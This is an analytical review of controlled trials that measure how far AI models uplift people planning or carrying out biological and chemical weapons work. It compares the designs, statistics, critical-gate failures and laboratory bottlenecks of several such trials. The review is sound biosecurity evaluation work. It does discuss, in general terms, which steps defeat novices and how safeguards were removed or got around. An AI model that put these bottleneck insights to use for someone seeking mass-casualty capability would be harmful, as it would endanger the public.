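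Participants also lack an attacker's motivation. They may give up on a difficult search that a determined person would finish, and if a model spares them that search, the trial will overstate how much the model would help the determined person. But they may also accept the model's first answer instead of pressing it for a better one, which would understate uplift. Bonuses for success would make people try harder, though Paskov and colleagues point out that bonuses also give the control group a reason to cheat. People who know they have been assigned to work without a model may feel disadvantaged and try less hard, which would inflate the apparent uplift.

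If participants prompt poorly, a trial's estimate will be too low for skilled users. In Zhang and colleagues' study, models working alone often outscored novices who had similar models to help them. In Active Site's trial, 40% of the model group never uploaded a picture, although a photograph might have helped with troubleshooting. More use of the models might not have helped, since heavier users did no better on the one task where the researchers checked. And if real attackers prompt just as badly, the estimate is accurate for the present. An expert quoted by Paskov and colleagues complained that people fail to distinguish how well users do with a model now from how well they would do after a few years of practice.

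Refusals also lower the measured uplift. A trial with a safeguarded model measures what the public product adds, and it will underestimate how much the model could help someone who gets past the safeguards. Active Site left out the classifiers, so its trial may overstate the help available from the ordinary product. However, safeguards don't always make much difference. In Zhang and colleagues' study, nearly 90% of the people with models gave no sign of difficulty in getting past them.

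Control participants who use AI anyway pull the estimated effect towards zero. Suppose 5% of people succeed without a model and 17% succeed with one. If a quarter of the control group secretly uses a model and benefits as much as the treatment group, the control group's success rate rises to 8%. The trial then shows a difference of 9 percentage points instead of 12, and a ratio of 2.1 instead of 3.4. One of RAND's interviewees contrasted this with drug trials, in which patients in the control group can rarely get hold of the drug. Active Site's trial seems to have had little of this unauthorized use. Four of its 76 control participants admitted to occasional use, and excluding them didn't change any conclusions, though others may have used AI without admitting it.

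Finally, the models are usually out of date by the time the results are published. Active Site's trial ended in August 2025, and the paper appeared the following February. If newer models are more helpful, the published figure underestimates current uplift, although stronger safeguards could offset this. Models can also change during a trial. Active Site's participants gained access to new releases in the last weeks, so the result describes a changing set of models. A researcher working on a cybersecurity trial told Paskov and colleagues that a model had begun to refuse more requests after an update, and that the earlier version was no longer available.

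Poor prompting, refusals, contaminated control groups and ageing models mostly hide uplift, so they matter especially when a trial finds none. Short time limits and missing stages are a bigger concern when a trial finds large uplift, especially if participants only wrote plans or answered questions. There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out. In a post for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, someone who helped run Active Site's trial writes that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate AI's real-world effect.

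### Proposals for better trials

Some remedies are fairly simple. Paskov and colleagues collect suggestions such as recording participants' skill with AI and balancing it between the groups, giving controls restricted laptops, and letting them admit to cheating at the end without penalty. Developers could guarantee access to a fixed version of a model for the length of a study. Researchers could also score each step of a task, which helps with low statistical power because it gives some information even when almost nobody finishes. But more progress on the early steps need not mean that more people will complete the task.

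Other remedies require organisations to cooperate. Shared libraries of tasks would make trials easier to compare, and researchers could ask experts beforehand what a given result would imply about real risk. Secrecy is harder to solve: three of the 16 studies interviewees discussed were unlikely ever to be published, for security or commercial reasons, so the public record may not be representative. Paskov and colleagues suggest giving full details to vetted readers and a summary to everyone else. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* goes further towards a common standard, with 33 guidelines that draw on practice in medicine, economics, psychology and software engineering.

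The most detailed proposal for a decision rule is *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights. They tested the rule on written plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks. The 527 participants had to have a level of training between a set minimum and maximum. One group planned with a model from the start, another planned with only the internet, and a third planned with the internet on one day and revised its plans with a model on another. Facilitators removed phrases such as "the LLM told me" so that the experts scoring the plans would not know which had involved a model.

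Under the rule, a model provides material uplift if it improves at least one measure of plan quality by at least 10% of that measure's range, and the improvement is statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The improvement must appear both in plans written from scratch and in revised plans. Setting such a rule in advance makes it much harder to explain away an unwelcome result. In this test, only the radiological plans met the rule's criteria.

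But the rule can miss real uplift. On a scale from 0 to 100%, a tenth of the range is ten percentage points, so a model that raised the estimated chance of success from 1% to 9% would not count, although that is a ninefold increase. Nor would a model that greatly helped people to write plans but not to revise them. These strict requirements do make false alarms less likely. The comparison for revised plans could instead overstate uplift, because no group revised its plans with the internet alone. Some of the improvement could come from four more hours of work, and a fourth group that revised with only the internet would separate the effect of the extra time from that of the model.

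Concealing which group produced the work may be less effective when judges score written plans than when they score laboratory samples. Zhang and colleagues found that answers written with a model's help were longer and contained more step-by-step lists. An expert judge might recognise that style or score it too highly.

Trials are still slow. Active Site's took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million, and four leading models came out while it was running. The METR post therefore proposes large trials about twice a year, each covering several models, with benchmarks for the releases in between. According to the post, people who can run such trials well are scarcer than the money. Letting the same participants use several models adds little to the cost, but the trial then measures only the models' combined effect. Estimating each model's effect would require a separate group for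 each, and those groups would have to be large if success were as rare as in Active Site's trial. The proposal also depends on developers being able to tighten a model's safeguards if a later trial reveals a problem, so for open-weight models the trial would have to come before the release.

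## Trials of planning and problem-solving on paper

Most uplift trials test participants on paper because laboratory work is slow and expensive. Participants either write a plan, which experts grade, or answer hard biology questions with known answers. The first of these trials found no clear benefit from having a model. From 2025 on, people with models often scored well above people with only the internet, though in Anthropic's trials the graders kept finding errors that would have made the plans fail.

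### The trials of 2023 and 2024

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, RAND, 2024) reports one of the first controlled trials. Small teams played the role of attackers and planned a biological attack. RAND randomly assigned 15 teams to use either the internet alone or the internet and a language model from the summer of 2023, and found no statistically significant difference in how viable their plans were. Gupta and colleagues give the p-value as 0.64, which means that if the models had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large 64% of the time.

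RAND concluded that planning a biological attack was beyond what these models could help with. The trial's fifteen cells are too few to support that conclusion on their own. Even if they were split eight to seven, the trial would have had an 80% chance of detecting uplift only if models raised the average score by about one and a half standard deviations, enough for the average cell with a model to beat about 93% of the cells without one. The plans themselves are better evidence, since those written with a model still had major flaws. But the cells used public models with their safeguards on, and refusals hindered them, so the result is weak evidence about a model without safeguards. RAND also acknowledged that it had not measured how far the models fell short, which left open whether the next generation would close the gap.

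OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reported a larger trial in the same month. The 100 participants were 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Some had GPT-4 as well as the internet, and the rest had only the internet. Accuracy on a ten-point scale was 0.88 points higher with GPT-4 among the experts and 0.25 points higher among the students. The gains in completeness were 0.82 and 0.41. OpenAI called this "at most a mild uplift" and said it was not large enough to be conclusive.

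None of these gains was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons. The correction divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of tests, so with ten tests, each p-value would have to be below 0.5%. This reduces false alarms but makes real effects harder to detect. With 25 experts in each group, a single test at the 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.8 standard deviations. At the 0.5% level, the difference would have to be about one standard deviation for the same chance of detection, so OpenAI could easily have missed a moderate effect.

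The experts' gain in accuracy also fell just short of a tenth of the scale, the minimum that Gupta and colleagues later required for material uplift. Neither the experts' gain nor the students' can be clearly distinguished from zero, so the gap between them can't be either. Experts did appear to gain more, as one would expect if knowledge helps people ask good questions and notice bad answers.

Gupta and colleagues also list a trial that Anthropic ran in 2024 with 30 experts in three groups. The trial tested Claude 3 with its usual safeguards and a version trained only to be helpful, and found no significant uplift.

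### Anthropic's planning trials from 2025

To supplement quizzes with tests on real people, Anthropic ran trials in 2025 in which novices planned how to acquire a biological weapon. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes the design. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a comprehensive plan. The control group had basic internet resources, and the others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed rubric.

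Gupta and colleagues report an uplift ratio of 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. Zhang and colleagues write that these Anthropic trials contributed to the company's decision to release Opus 4 under stricter safeguards.

The ratios compare rubric scores, which have a maximum. If that maximum is 100%, a ratio of 2.53 is possible only when the control group averages less than 40%, so a later trial whose controls averaged 40% or more could not reproduce it, however good the model was. In groups of eight to ten, one or two unusually capable people can also change the average a lot. Gupta and colleagues call the analysis descriptive, meaning that it reports the ratios without a formal test.

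Such trials were still rare among developers. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute counted only one, by Anthropic, across seven leading companies.

Later in 2025, Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.5 with biologists instead of novices. The biologists had doctoral-level training but no background in weapons or defence, and they had to write a complete laboratory protocol for producing a virus that is hard to make. The group of ten with the model scored 1.97 times as high as the group of 11 with only the internet.

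In 2026 Anthropic repeated the task for Claude Mythos Preview and reported the results in the model's system card, which describes the model and its safety tests. Six people had only the internet, ten had Claude Opus 4.6, and 12 had a version of Mythos Preview without safeguards. Everyone had 16 hours over three days. The rubric had 96 points and 18 critical gates, and failing any one gate would make the whole procedure fail.

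The group with Mythos Preview averaged 0.64 of the available points, against 0.37 for the control group, a difference Anthropic describes as significant. *Section 2*, an outside summary of that part of the card, gives a lower control score of 0.27. The card's chart probably also includes the 11 controls from the Opus 4.5 trial, and 0.27 would be their average. If they had averaged 0.37, the ratio of 1.97 between that trial's two groups would put the group with Opus 4.5 at 0.73, above the chart's highest average of 0.68. An average of 0.27 would put that group at about 0.53.

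On that reading, the ratio fell from 1.97 with Opus 4.5 to 1.73 with Mythos Preview, while the difference hardly changed, at 26 and 27 percentage points. People with the newer model did better than people with the older one, but the second control group also did better than the first. The ratios alone would suggest that the newer model helped less.

### Plans that score well and still fail

The critical gates better indicate whether a protocol could work. Protocols written with Mythos Preview failed an average of 4.3 of the 18 gates, compared with 6.6 for Opus 4.6. Anthropic would have considered an average below 1.8 notable. The best protocols in both groups failed two gates, and nobody produced a complete one. Anthropic points out that even a perfect protocol would leave a large gap between writing and execution, because the laboratory work is difficult for experts too.

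An average number of failures is a poor guide to how often somebody will avoid them all. Suppose, purely for illustration, that every gate is equally hard and that passing one has no bearing on the others. If people fail an average of 6.6 gates, the chance of a protocol with no failures is

(1 − 6.6/18)¹⁸ ≈ 0.03%.

With an average of 4.3 failures, the chance of a complete protocol is about 0.7%, roughly 27 times as high. The real gates are surely not equal or independent, so these figures are not estimates. But they show how a modest improvement in the average could accompany a large proportional increase in complete protocols, even if these were still too rare to expect one in a group of 12.

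Anthropic also asked ten biologists to spend up to 16 hours with Mythos Preview developing a plan for a catastrophic biological attack. Several outside experts graded each plan. No plan both depended heavily on the model's help and was likely to succeed, and the graders thought the results were in line with those for earlier models. They noticed that the model sometimes elaborated on a participant's unworkable idea without questioning it. The exercise had no control group, so it did not measure uplift, only whether people with the model could reach a dangerous standard.

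Anthropic changed the format again for Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026. Five teams each had a biologist, an operations specialist and a skilled user of language models, so they were more like a small organised group than a lone attacker. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, with the least in acquisition and production. Every plan had at least one critical gap. Again there was no control group, and people's reports of how much a model helped them are weaker evidence than a comparison of work done with and without it.

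A separate trial concerned new chemical agents. Seven chemists with doctorates could use the model, and three had only the internet. Anthropic describes the uplift as significant, but with only three people in the control group, one unusually weak chemist could account for much of the difference between the groups.

The most striking result came from a harmless task, in which six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to design a defence against a hypothetical crop disease. Three of the biologists were specialists in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist teams outperformed all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. Anthropic took this to suggest that access to Mythos 5 had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. The result fits that interpretation, since generalists would take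 the top two places one time in five if specialist knowledge made no difference. But three teams on each side are too few to rule out a moderate advantage for specialists. Nobody did the task without the model, so it is also unclear how large an advantage the specialists would have had without it.

The graders estimated that the same work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. That would be an enormous time saving, but the figure is the graders' judgement, because nobody did the work without AI for comparison.

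The later trials concentrate on experts partly because Anthropic already treats its strongest models as able to give significant help to people with a basic technical education. The company is still unsure whether a model can replace scarce specialists. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside review of a later model, encourages Anthropic to scale up its evaluations with people and to work with third parties on new ones. Larger groups would help, since the largest group in the virus protocol trials had only 12 members.

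### Two panels, two answers

The trial by Gupta and colleagues was much larger, with 139 participants in its biological part alone. They had taken at least one college course in a relevant subject but had not completed a degree in it. They showed no material uplift from an unreleased Amazon model in biology, which was the least worrying of the four areas.

Experts nevertheless rated the model's instruction as equal to an expert's, or better, in 19% of the biological cases, well above the 10% that Gupta and colleagues had set as a warning sign. A model can therefore give expert-level explanations to some users without measurably improving the group's plans. Perhaps the participants could have found enough of the same information online, or they failed to use what the model gave them. The trial doesn't distinguish between these possibilities.

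Two panels graded every plan: a panel of scientists, and an operational panel of people with experience of terrorism research, the military, intelligence or law enforcement. For the biological plans written or revised with the model, the scientists put the average chance of delivering the weapon at 7%, while the operational panel put it at 25%. Their estimates of the chance of mass casualties were 2.6% and 19.6%, a difference of more than sevenfold, which is larger than any uplift ratio in the planning trials. The disagreement affects comparisons between groups less, because the same panel grades both, but it makes the absolute figures very unreliable.

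### Novices and difficult biology questions

Zhang and colleagues avoided much of this problem by using mostly questions with known answers. Their 57 novices worked on eight sets of tasks covering laboratory troubleshooting, virology, molecular biology and programming for biology.

Ten of the novices, mostly with backgrounds such as English, film or psychology, worked on 206 shorter problems from six of the sets. They alternated between using the internet alone and using it with models, which helps to separate the effect of the models from differences in ability. The other 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, worked on longer tasks, and each person was in only one condition. People in the model condition could consult several leading models of mid-2025 and compare the answers. The time limit was 90 minutes for most of the shorter problems and up to 13 hours for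 the longest task.

People with models did better on seven of the eight sets. On the Virology Capabilities Test they scored 27.7%, against 5.1% for people without models. On a similar test about human pathogens, the scores were 41.3% and 10.4%. The largest difference was on a programming task, where the scores were 77.8% and 16.7%. Nobody in either group scored above zero on the eighth set, which was another programming task.

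More time generally raised the scores of people with models but barely changed those of the control group, which showed little sign of catching up within the time allowed.

Novices with models also beat the experts' average on three of the four sets that had expert scores. On the Virology Capabilities Test, for example, the experts had scored 22.2%. But the novices had up to 90 minutes for each question, while the experts had 15 to 30. The experts also worked without models, so the comparison does not show that a novice with a model would beat an expert with one.

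The novices were often wrong without knowing it, which could waste months of an attacker's work. When people with models said they were 100% confident, they scored about 45% on average, compared with about 35% for equally confident people in the control group.

### Criticism of the fourfold figure

The paper's headline figure of 4.16 (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87) is an odds ratio, though the paper describes novices with models as 4.16 times as accurate. If accuracy without models is 5%, the interval corresponds to an accuracy with models of roughly 12% to 27%, or 2.4 to 5.3 times the control rate. That is still strong evidence of uplift on these tasks. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, repeats the paper's wording that novices with models were "4.16 times more accurate".

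The overall figure also depends on the choice of tasks. The average score of the group with models was about 5.4 times the control group's on the Virology Capabilities Test and 4.0 times on the pathogen test, but 0.9 times on the long virology task, where the group with models scored 53.4% and the control group 58.2%. Ten people did all the short questions, so the study covers a much narrower range of users than of questions. Some participants also had experience in testing language models, which an ordinary novice would lack.

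*Novice Uplift?*, a blog post drafted with the help of a language model, objects that absolute accuracy remained low and that nobody did any laboratory work. It also argues that the long virology task was the only one with plausible potential for misuse. If so, the one sensitive task showed no uplift, and most of the questions gave a model no reason to refuse, which would help explain why most participants had little trouble with safeguards.

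The point about safeguards is good, but the rest of the argument is less convincing because the long virology task had its own faults. Participants received the key paper at the start, and the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions for one section. Treating only openly sensitive tasks as relevant to misuse is also too narrow, since an attacker would need help with ordinary laboratory problems as well.

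### When the user holds the model back

On most of the task sets where Zhang and colleagues could compare the two, the best model working alone outscored novices who had access to models. On a test of molecular biology, the model scored 49.2% and the novices 25.3%. On a set of practical research questions, the scores were 60.5% and 42.2%. Some novices presumably rejected correct answers or asked the wrong questions. The exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, on which the novices scored 27.8% and the best model 21.1%. A few participants had found some of those questions online, which may have helped them.

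Anthropic saw something similar with doctoral-level biologists. It ran Mythos Preview five times on the virus protocol, with additional tools and no human participant. The runs scored between the 50th and 83rd percentiles of the biologists who had used the model, and averaged 4.0 critical failures compared with the biologists' 4.3. The biologists seem to have added little to what the model could write alone.

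A very small experiment shows how much results can depend on the person. In *Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure*, Esvelt (2025) had 12 biologists with graduate training spend an hour predicting what would happen if someone released mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of normal biological molecules. They did this before a report on the dangers of these bacteria came out. Ten used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the web, and two used only the web.

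The people with Claude averaged 28.5 out of 100, compared with 43.5 for the two people without it. The difference was not significant, and a significant result was very unlikely with only two controls. A magazine article from 2010 scored 36 on the same rubric. Claude's answers often included confident but misleading arguments that the bacteria would be harmless, and most users accepted them.

Esvelt, one of the report's authors, then questioned the same model for 15 minutes while trying not to give anything away. The resulting summary scored 80.2. A smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, scored about 5 with similar prompting. Esvelt suggests that models can at first explain a new threat only to someone who already knows of it, later to other experts, and finally to unskilled people. If this is right, tests by informed experts could give early warning.

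The evidence for these stages is thin. Esvelt was a single user who knew the right answer, and asking a model to reconsider at the right moment can itself be a hint. Copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet graded the summaries and may have favoured those written by the same model. The gap between 28.5 and 80.2 still suggests that a trial's result depends on the kind of user as well as the model.

### The results together

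The table lists the main controlled results in rough chronological order. It includes Reflection's small trial of Beam, in which the baseline was another language model.

| Trial and model | Participants | Baseline | Outcome measure | Result with the model | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, models of summer 2023 | 15 cells | Internet | Viability of plans | No clear difference | p = 0.64 |
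| OpenAI, GPT-4 | 50 experts | Internet | Accuracy, ten-point scale | 0.88 points higher | Not significant after correction |
| OpenAI, GPT-4 | 50 students | Internet | Accuracy, ten-point scale | 0.25 points higher | Not significant after correction |
| Esvelt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12 biologists | Internet | Prediction score out of 100 | 28.5 against 43.5 | Not significant; two controls |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | 8 to 10 per group | Internet | Rubric score for a plan | 2.53 times the control | Descriptive only |
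| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4 | 8 to 10 per group | Internet | Rubric score for a plan | 1.70 times the control | Descriptive only |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.5 | 21 doctoral-level biologists | Internet | Rubric score for a protocol | 1.97 times the control | Groups of 10 and 11 |
| Zhang and colleagues, several models | 57 novices | Internet | Accuracy on biology tasks | About 17% against 5% | Odds ratio 4.16 (2.63 to 6.87) |
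| Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview | 18 doctoral-level biologists | Internet | Rubric score for a protocol | 0.64 against 0.37 | Significant; groups of 12 and 6 |
| Gupta and colleagues, Amazon model | 139 people with some biology | Internet | Expert ratings of plans | No material uplift | Rule required significance and a gain of 10% of the scale |
| Reflection, Beam | 20 novices | Kimi K3 | Weighted plan score | Mean of 0.4 against 6.6 | Not significant |

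The figures in this table don't establish a rising or falling trend in uplift, because they don't all measure the same thing. OpenAI's mild uplift in 2024 was measured in points on a grader's scale, while the fourfold figure that Zhang and colleagues reported in 2026 refers to the odds of a correct answer. Anthropic's ratios of 2.53, 1.97 and 1.73 look like a decline, but the first comes from novices planning an acquisition and the other two from trained biologists writing a protocol.

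The models also had different safeguards. RAND's cells had to work around refusals, while Anthropic removed the safeguards before its trials, so this difference alone could explain part of any apparent increase from RAND's results to Anthropic's. The graders ranged from consultants with a rubric to copies of a language model, and even human experts can disagree widely, as Amazon's two panels did. The control groups changed too, as the apparent rise from 0.27 to 0.37 in Anthropic's protocol trials illustrates.

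The cleanest evidence of progress comes from a trial in which groups using Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview had the same task, rubric and time limit. The average number of critical failures fell from 6.6 with Opus 4.6 to 4.3 with Mythos Preview, but the groups had only ten and 12 people. An earlier group using Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6, so Opus 4.6 appeared to do worse than its predecessor. Anthropic cautions that some of the differences may be due to the conditions, since the earlier group could spread its 16 hours over four days.

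Developers could make later results easier to compare with earlier ones by keeping the old plans and having graders rescore them, mixed in with the new plans, without knowing which are which. This would remove differences between graders, but only fresh random assignment would address differences between participants.

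## Trials in the laboratory

Few researchers have run uplift trials in which novices do laboratory work instead of writing about it. Apart from their own trial, Hong and colleagues knew only of small pilots and short studies. Laboratory trials can reveal failures that trials on paper miss, such as when a novice carries out a good plan badly or carefully follows a plausible plan that could not have worked.

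### A pilot at Los Alamos

One of the pilots took place at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre. Ten employees with no experience of laboratory biology tried to make harmless bacteria produce a particular protein, a job of about three days (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*). Five had access to OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and the other five had only the internet.

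Three of the five people with the model finished on their first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. If the model made no difference, chance would still produce a gap this large in its favour about one time in four. The paper reports that the totals after a second attempt were four with the model and three without, but it mentions only one further success among the controls, which would make their total two. Experts briefly helped anyone in either group who got stuck. This probably raised both success rates, and it may have hidden some uplift if the group that struggled more also received more help.

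The observations are more informative than the totals. In early tests, a version of ChatGPT that could handle video and sound often mentioned a red button when instructing volunteers on equipment that had none. The o1 model seemed to avoid this problem, but participants said its answers were often so long that reading them slowed their work. Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that people and circumstances vary too much for formal significance tests, and that uplift studies should record in detail where people succeed and fail. Such records are valuable, but they can't show whether a difference between two groups is due to more than chance.

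### The Active Site trial

Active Site's eight-week trial with 153 novices was about fifteen times as large. The main outcome depended on three tasks, known as the core sequence: keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. In two other tasks, participants measured very small volumes of liquid and an amount of genetic material. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no teacher. The organisers told them the goal of each task and left them to find a method and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

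Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the core sequence, as did five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The risk ratio was 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62). The table also lists the rates for the separate tasks, some from Active Site's own summary.

| Task | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes | 82% | 78% |
| Keeping cells alive | 68.8% | 55.3% |
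| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring genetic material | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The group with models did better on every task except assembling DNA, but none of these differences was statistically significant in the analysis of all participants. The difference on the cell task came closest to significance (p = 0.059). People with models also succeeded at that task about six days sooner on average and in fewer attempts.

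Only nine people finished the core sequence, so a little luck could have reversed the result. Two more successes in the model group would have raised the ratio from 0.79 to about 1.2. The nine were also probably good at most of the work, which would make them unusual. If success on one task were unrelated to success on another, only about 2% of people with models and 1.2% of those without would have completed all three tasks, far below the actual rate in either group. The design explains some of this gap, because people had to succeed with the cells before they could try to produce the virus. But even allowing for that link, the expected rates would be only about 3% and 2%. Nine people are far too few to show whether models help people with such broad ability.

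Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together, allowing for differences in difficulty and in people's ability. They estimate that language models multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A credible interval contains the true value with the stated probability if the statistical model's assumptions hold. They put the probability that language models help at all on such a task at about 86%. For the core sequence itself, the estimated ratio is 1.32. The researchers had not planned this analysis before the trial, so it deserves less weight.

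Hong and colleagues also divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and the group with models was ahead at all but the final step of the DNA task. (Active Site's summary counts 17 steps, with the model group ahead at 16.) If the steps were independent coin tosses, a score of 21 or better would occur less than once in 100,000 tries. But anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has already passed the first four, so an early lead tends to carry over into later steps. When they looked at how far each person got, the probability that models had helped was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. That is reasonable evidence of a modest benefit, mostly in getting started and making progress.

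Participants with models sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Between the second week and the eighth, participants with models came to think the models helped them less, while those without models became more convinced that a model would have helped.

### What forecasters had expected

Most people who predicted this result expected a larger benefit. Before anyone knew the outcome, Parry and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists how many participants in each trial group would complete the core sequence. The table gives their median answers and the ratio between them.

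| Forecasters | Internet only | With models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists. The virologists, who knew the work best, were furthest from the actual success rates. They expected nearly a third of the novices to finish using only the internet, but about one in fifteen did. Perhaps people who have practised a skill for years forget how hard it was to learn. But the virologists also expected the smallest proportional benefit from models, a ratio of 1.3, which is close to the pooled estimate for the core sequence. All three groups of forecasters were small, and the differences between them were not statistically significant.

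The forecasters therefore overestimated both what novices could do alone and how much models would add. The trial helps correct the first mistake even though it could not measure uplift precisely. According to the METR post, experts had disagreed sharply about novices' ability, and later trials can now build on a measured baseline.

Three months later, Parry and colleagues told the forecasters the result and asked them about future trials. Most lowered their forecasts for people with models. Their new median forecast was 7% for a repeat of the trial in 2026 and 11% for one in 2030. If the control group's rate stayed at 6.6%, those figures would mean risk ratios of about 1.1 and 1.7. Such slow progress is plausible if the main obstacle in 2025 was the novices' lack of manual skill, but less plausible if it was the models' errors, which newer models may not make.

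### Errors in the plan or at the bench

The DNA task allows a comparison of these two explanations because its first part needs no manual skill. Participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a set of 17, and a suitable way to join them, before starting bench work. Hong and colleagues had noticed that models often got the DNA sequences and materials wrong. People with models requested materials sooner than the control group but chose correctly about as often. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, says in the article *Bio hazards* that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

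Even so, the original count suggested that most people got past the planning stage and that most failures happened during the lab work. Of the 60 people in the model group who requested any materials, 56 requested the right ones, but only 12 went on to complete the task.

In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, a team from SecureBio and RAND, challenged that reading in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* They point out that many of the 56 had requested several pieces of DNA, only some of them correct, so the team read the participants' laboratory notebooks to see what they had used in their last attempt. Twenty-seven had used a wrong combination of pieces, and another four had the right pieces but the wrong method.

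| People with models | Original count | Count from notebooks |
|---|---|---|
| Requested materials | 60 | 60 |
| Chose the right pieces | 56 | 33 |
| Also had a workable method | not counted | 29 |
| Completed the task | 12 | 12 |
| Success among those who could have succeeded | 21% | 41% |

On the new count, 65 of the 77 people failed the DNA task. The most common reason was a plan that could not have worked, which 31 people had. Another 17 had a workable plan but failed to carry it out, and the other 17 never requested materials.

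This weakens the claim that tacit knowledge explains the trial's result, but it does not rule out tacit knowledge as an obstacle, since 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan still failed. The 12 successes are also compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 26% to 59%. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can tell whether the people with a wrong plan would have succeeded with a right one. They may have been less careful in general, and so less likely to succeed at the bench even with a right plan.

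The figures also cover only the group with models. People in the internet-only group faced the same choice of pieces and methods without a model's advice, and 18% of them completed the task. If they made as many planning errors, the models' advice was no better or worse than what people could find online. If they made fewer, bad advice from the models may have made people's planning worse. Counting the errors in the internet-only group's notebooks would help to settle this.

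With better advice, about 32% of the model group might have completed the task, compared with 18% of the controls, a risk ratio of about 1.8. This rough estimate assumes that all 60 people who requested materials had started with a workable plan and that 41% of them, or about 25 people, had succeeded. It may be too high because the 29 people who did have workable plans were probably more capable than the rest, or too low because a better model could also have helped at the bench or helped some of the 17 people who never got started. The virus task would still have limited completion of the core sequence, since only 18% of the model group passed it. Attributing the weak overall result to bad advice would require a similar analysis of that task.

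### Whether newer models still make these mistakes

Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the serious mistakes that the mid-2025 models made on this task. The newer models also handle badly written prompts much better. This could matter a good deal for novices, who often don't know which details to include in a question. The team concludes that future trials with more advanced models could find greater uplift.

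*BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), a harder benchmark, tests whether models can plan complete DNA work that someone could carry out in a laboratory. The strongest model it covers, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, passed 27% of the tasks that required a full protocol. The failed plans were often nearly correct but contained an error that an experienced molecular biologist would have caught in a routine check. Few failures were due to missing basic knowledge.

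These two findings are compatible. Active Site made its DNA task simpler than real work, so a model could become reliable at that task and still fail at most of the harder ones. In both cases, the models make errors that novices would struggle to notice.

The benchmark also shows how much that inability might matter. When GPT-6 Astra had ten attempts at each of the 50 protocol tasks, it solved 36 of them at least once. An expert who could recognise the good plan among ten would therefore have a workable plan for up to 72% of the tasks, while a novice who accepted the first answer would have one for about 27%. Novices can make up some of the difference by trying a plan and seeing whether it fails. Active Site's participants could do this because they had unlimited attempts and got DNA test results within a day. Outside a trial, each failed attempt could take much more time and money.

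### Is tacit knowledge really the barrier?

The dispute about tacit knowledge arises partly because the term covers several things. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, an October 2026 article from SecureBio, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak distinguish three kinds. Weak tacit knowledge is expert judgement that people could write down but usually don't. Somatic tacit knowledge involves muscle memory and the senses. Communal tacit knowledge belongs to a group whose members have learned to work together.

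Jia and colleagues argue that it is more useful to ask how long each skill takes to learn and whether an attacker needs it. By their estimates, a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it. Learning to follow a whole procedure correctly and recognise common problems takes weeks to months. Learning to adapt a procedure to new conditions takes months to years, and learning to diagnose undocumented problems takes years. They accept that the most advanced skills are a barrier to novices, but claim that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only the basic ones.

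Some of their evidence is weak. They cite the roughly 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences that American universities awarded in 2022, and the 7,500 students a year who enter an international competition in engineering biology. But most of these people learned from teachers and more experienced colleagues, which is the kind of help that defenders of the tacit-knowledge barrier consider essential.

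Active Site's trial is better evidence because the participants had no teacher. Keeping cells alive was supposed to be a good example of a skill people learn from a mentor, since it depends on sterile technique and judging the health of cells by eye. More than half of the internet-only group managed it within eight weeks, which Hong and colleagues say was well above what they had expected. The low success rates on the other two core tasks suggest that tacit knowledge can still be a barrier, although planning errors account for many of the failures with DNA. The results therefore fit Jia and colleagues' view that some laboratory skills are much easier to pick up than others, and count against treating tacit knowledge as a single barrier.

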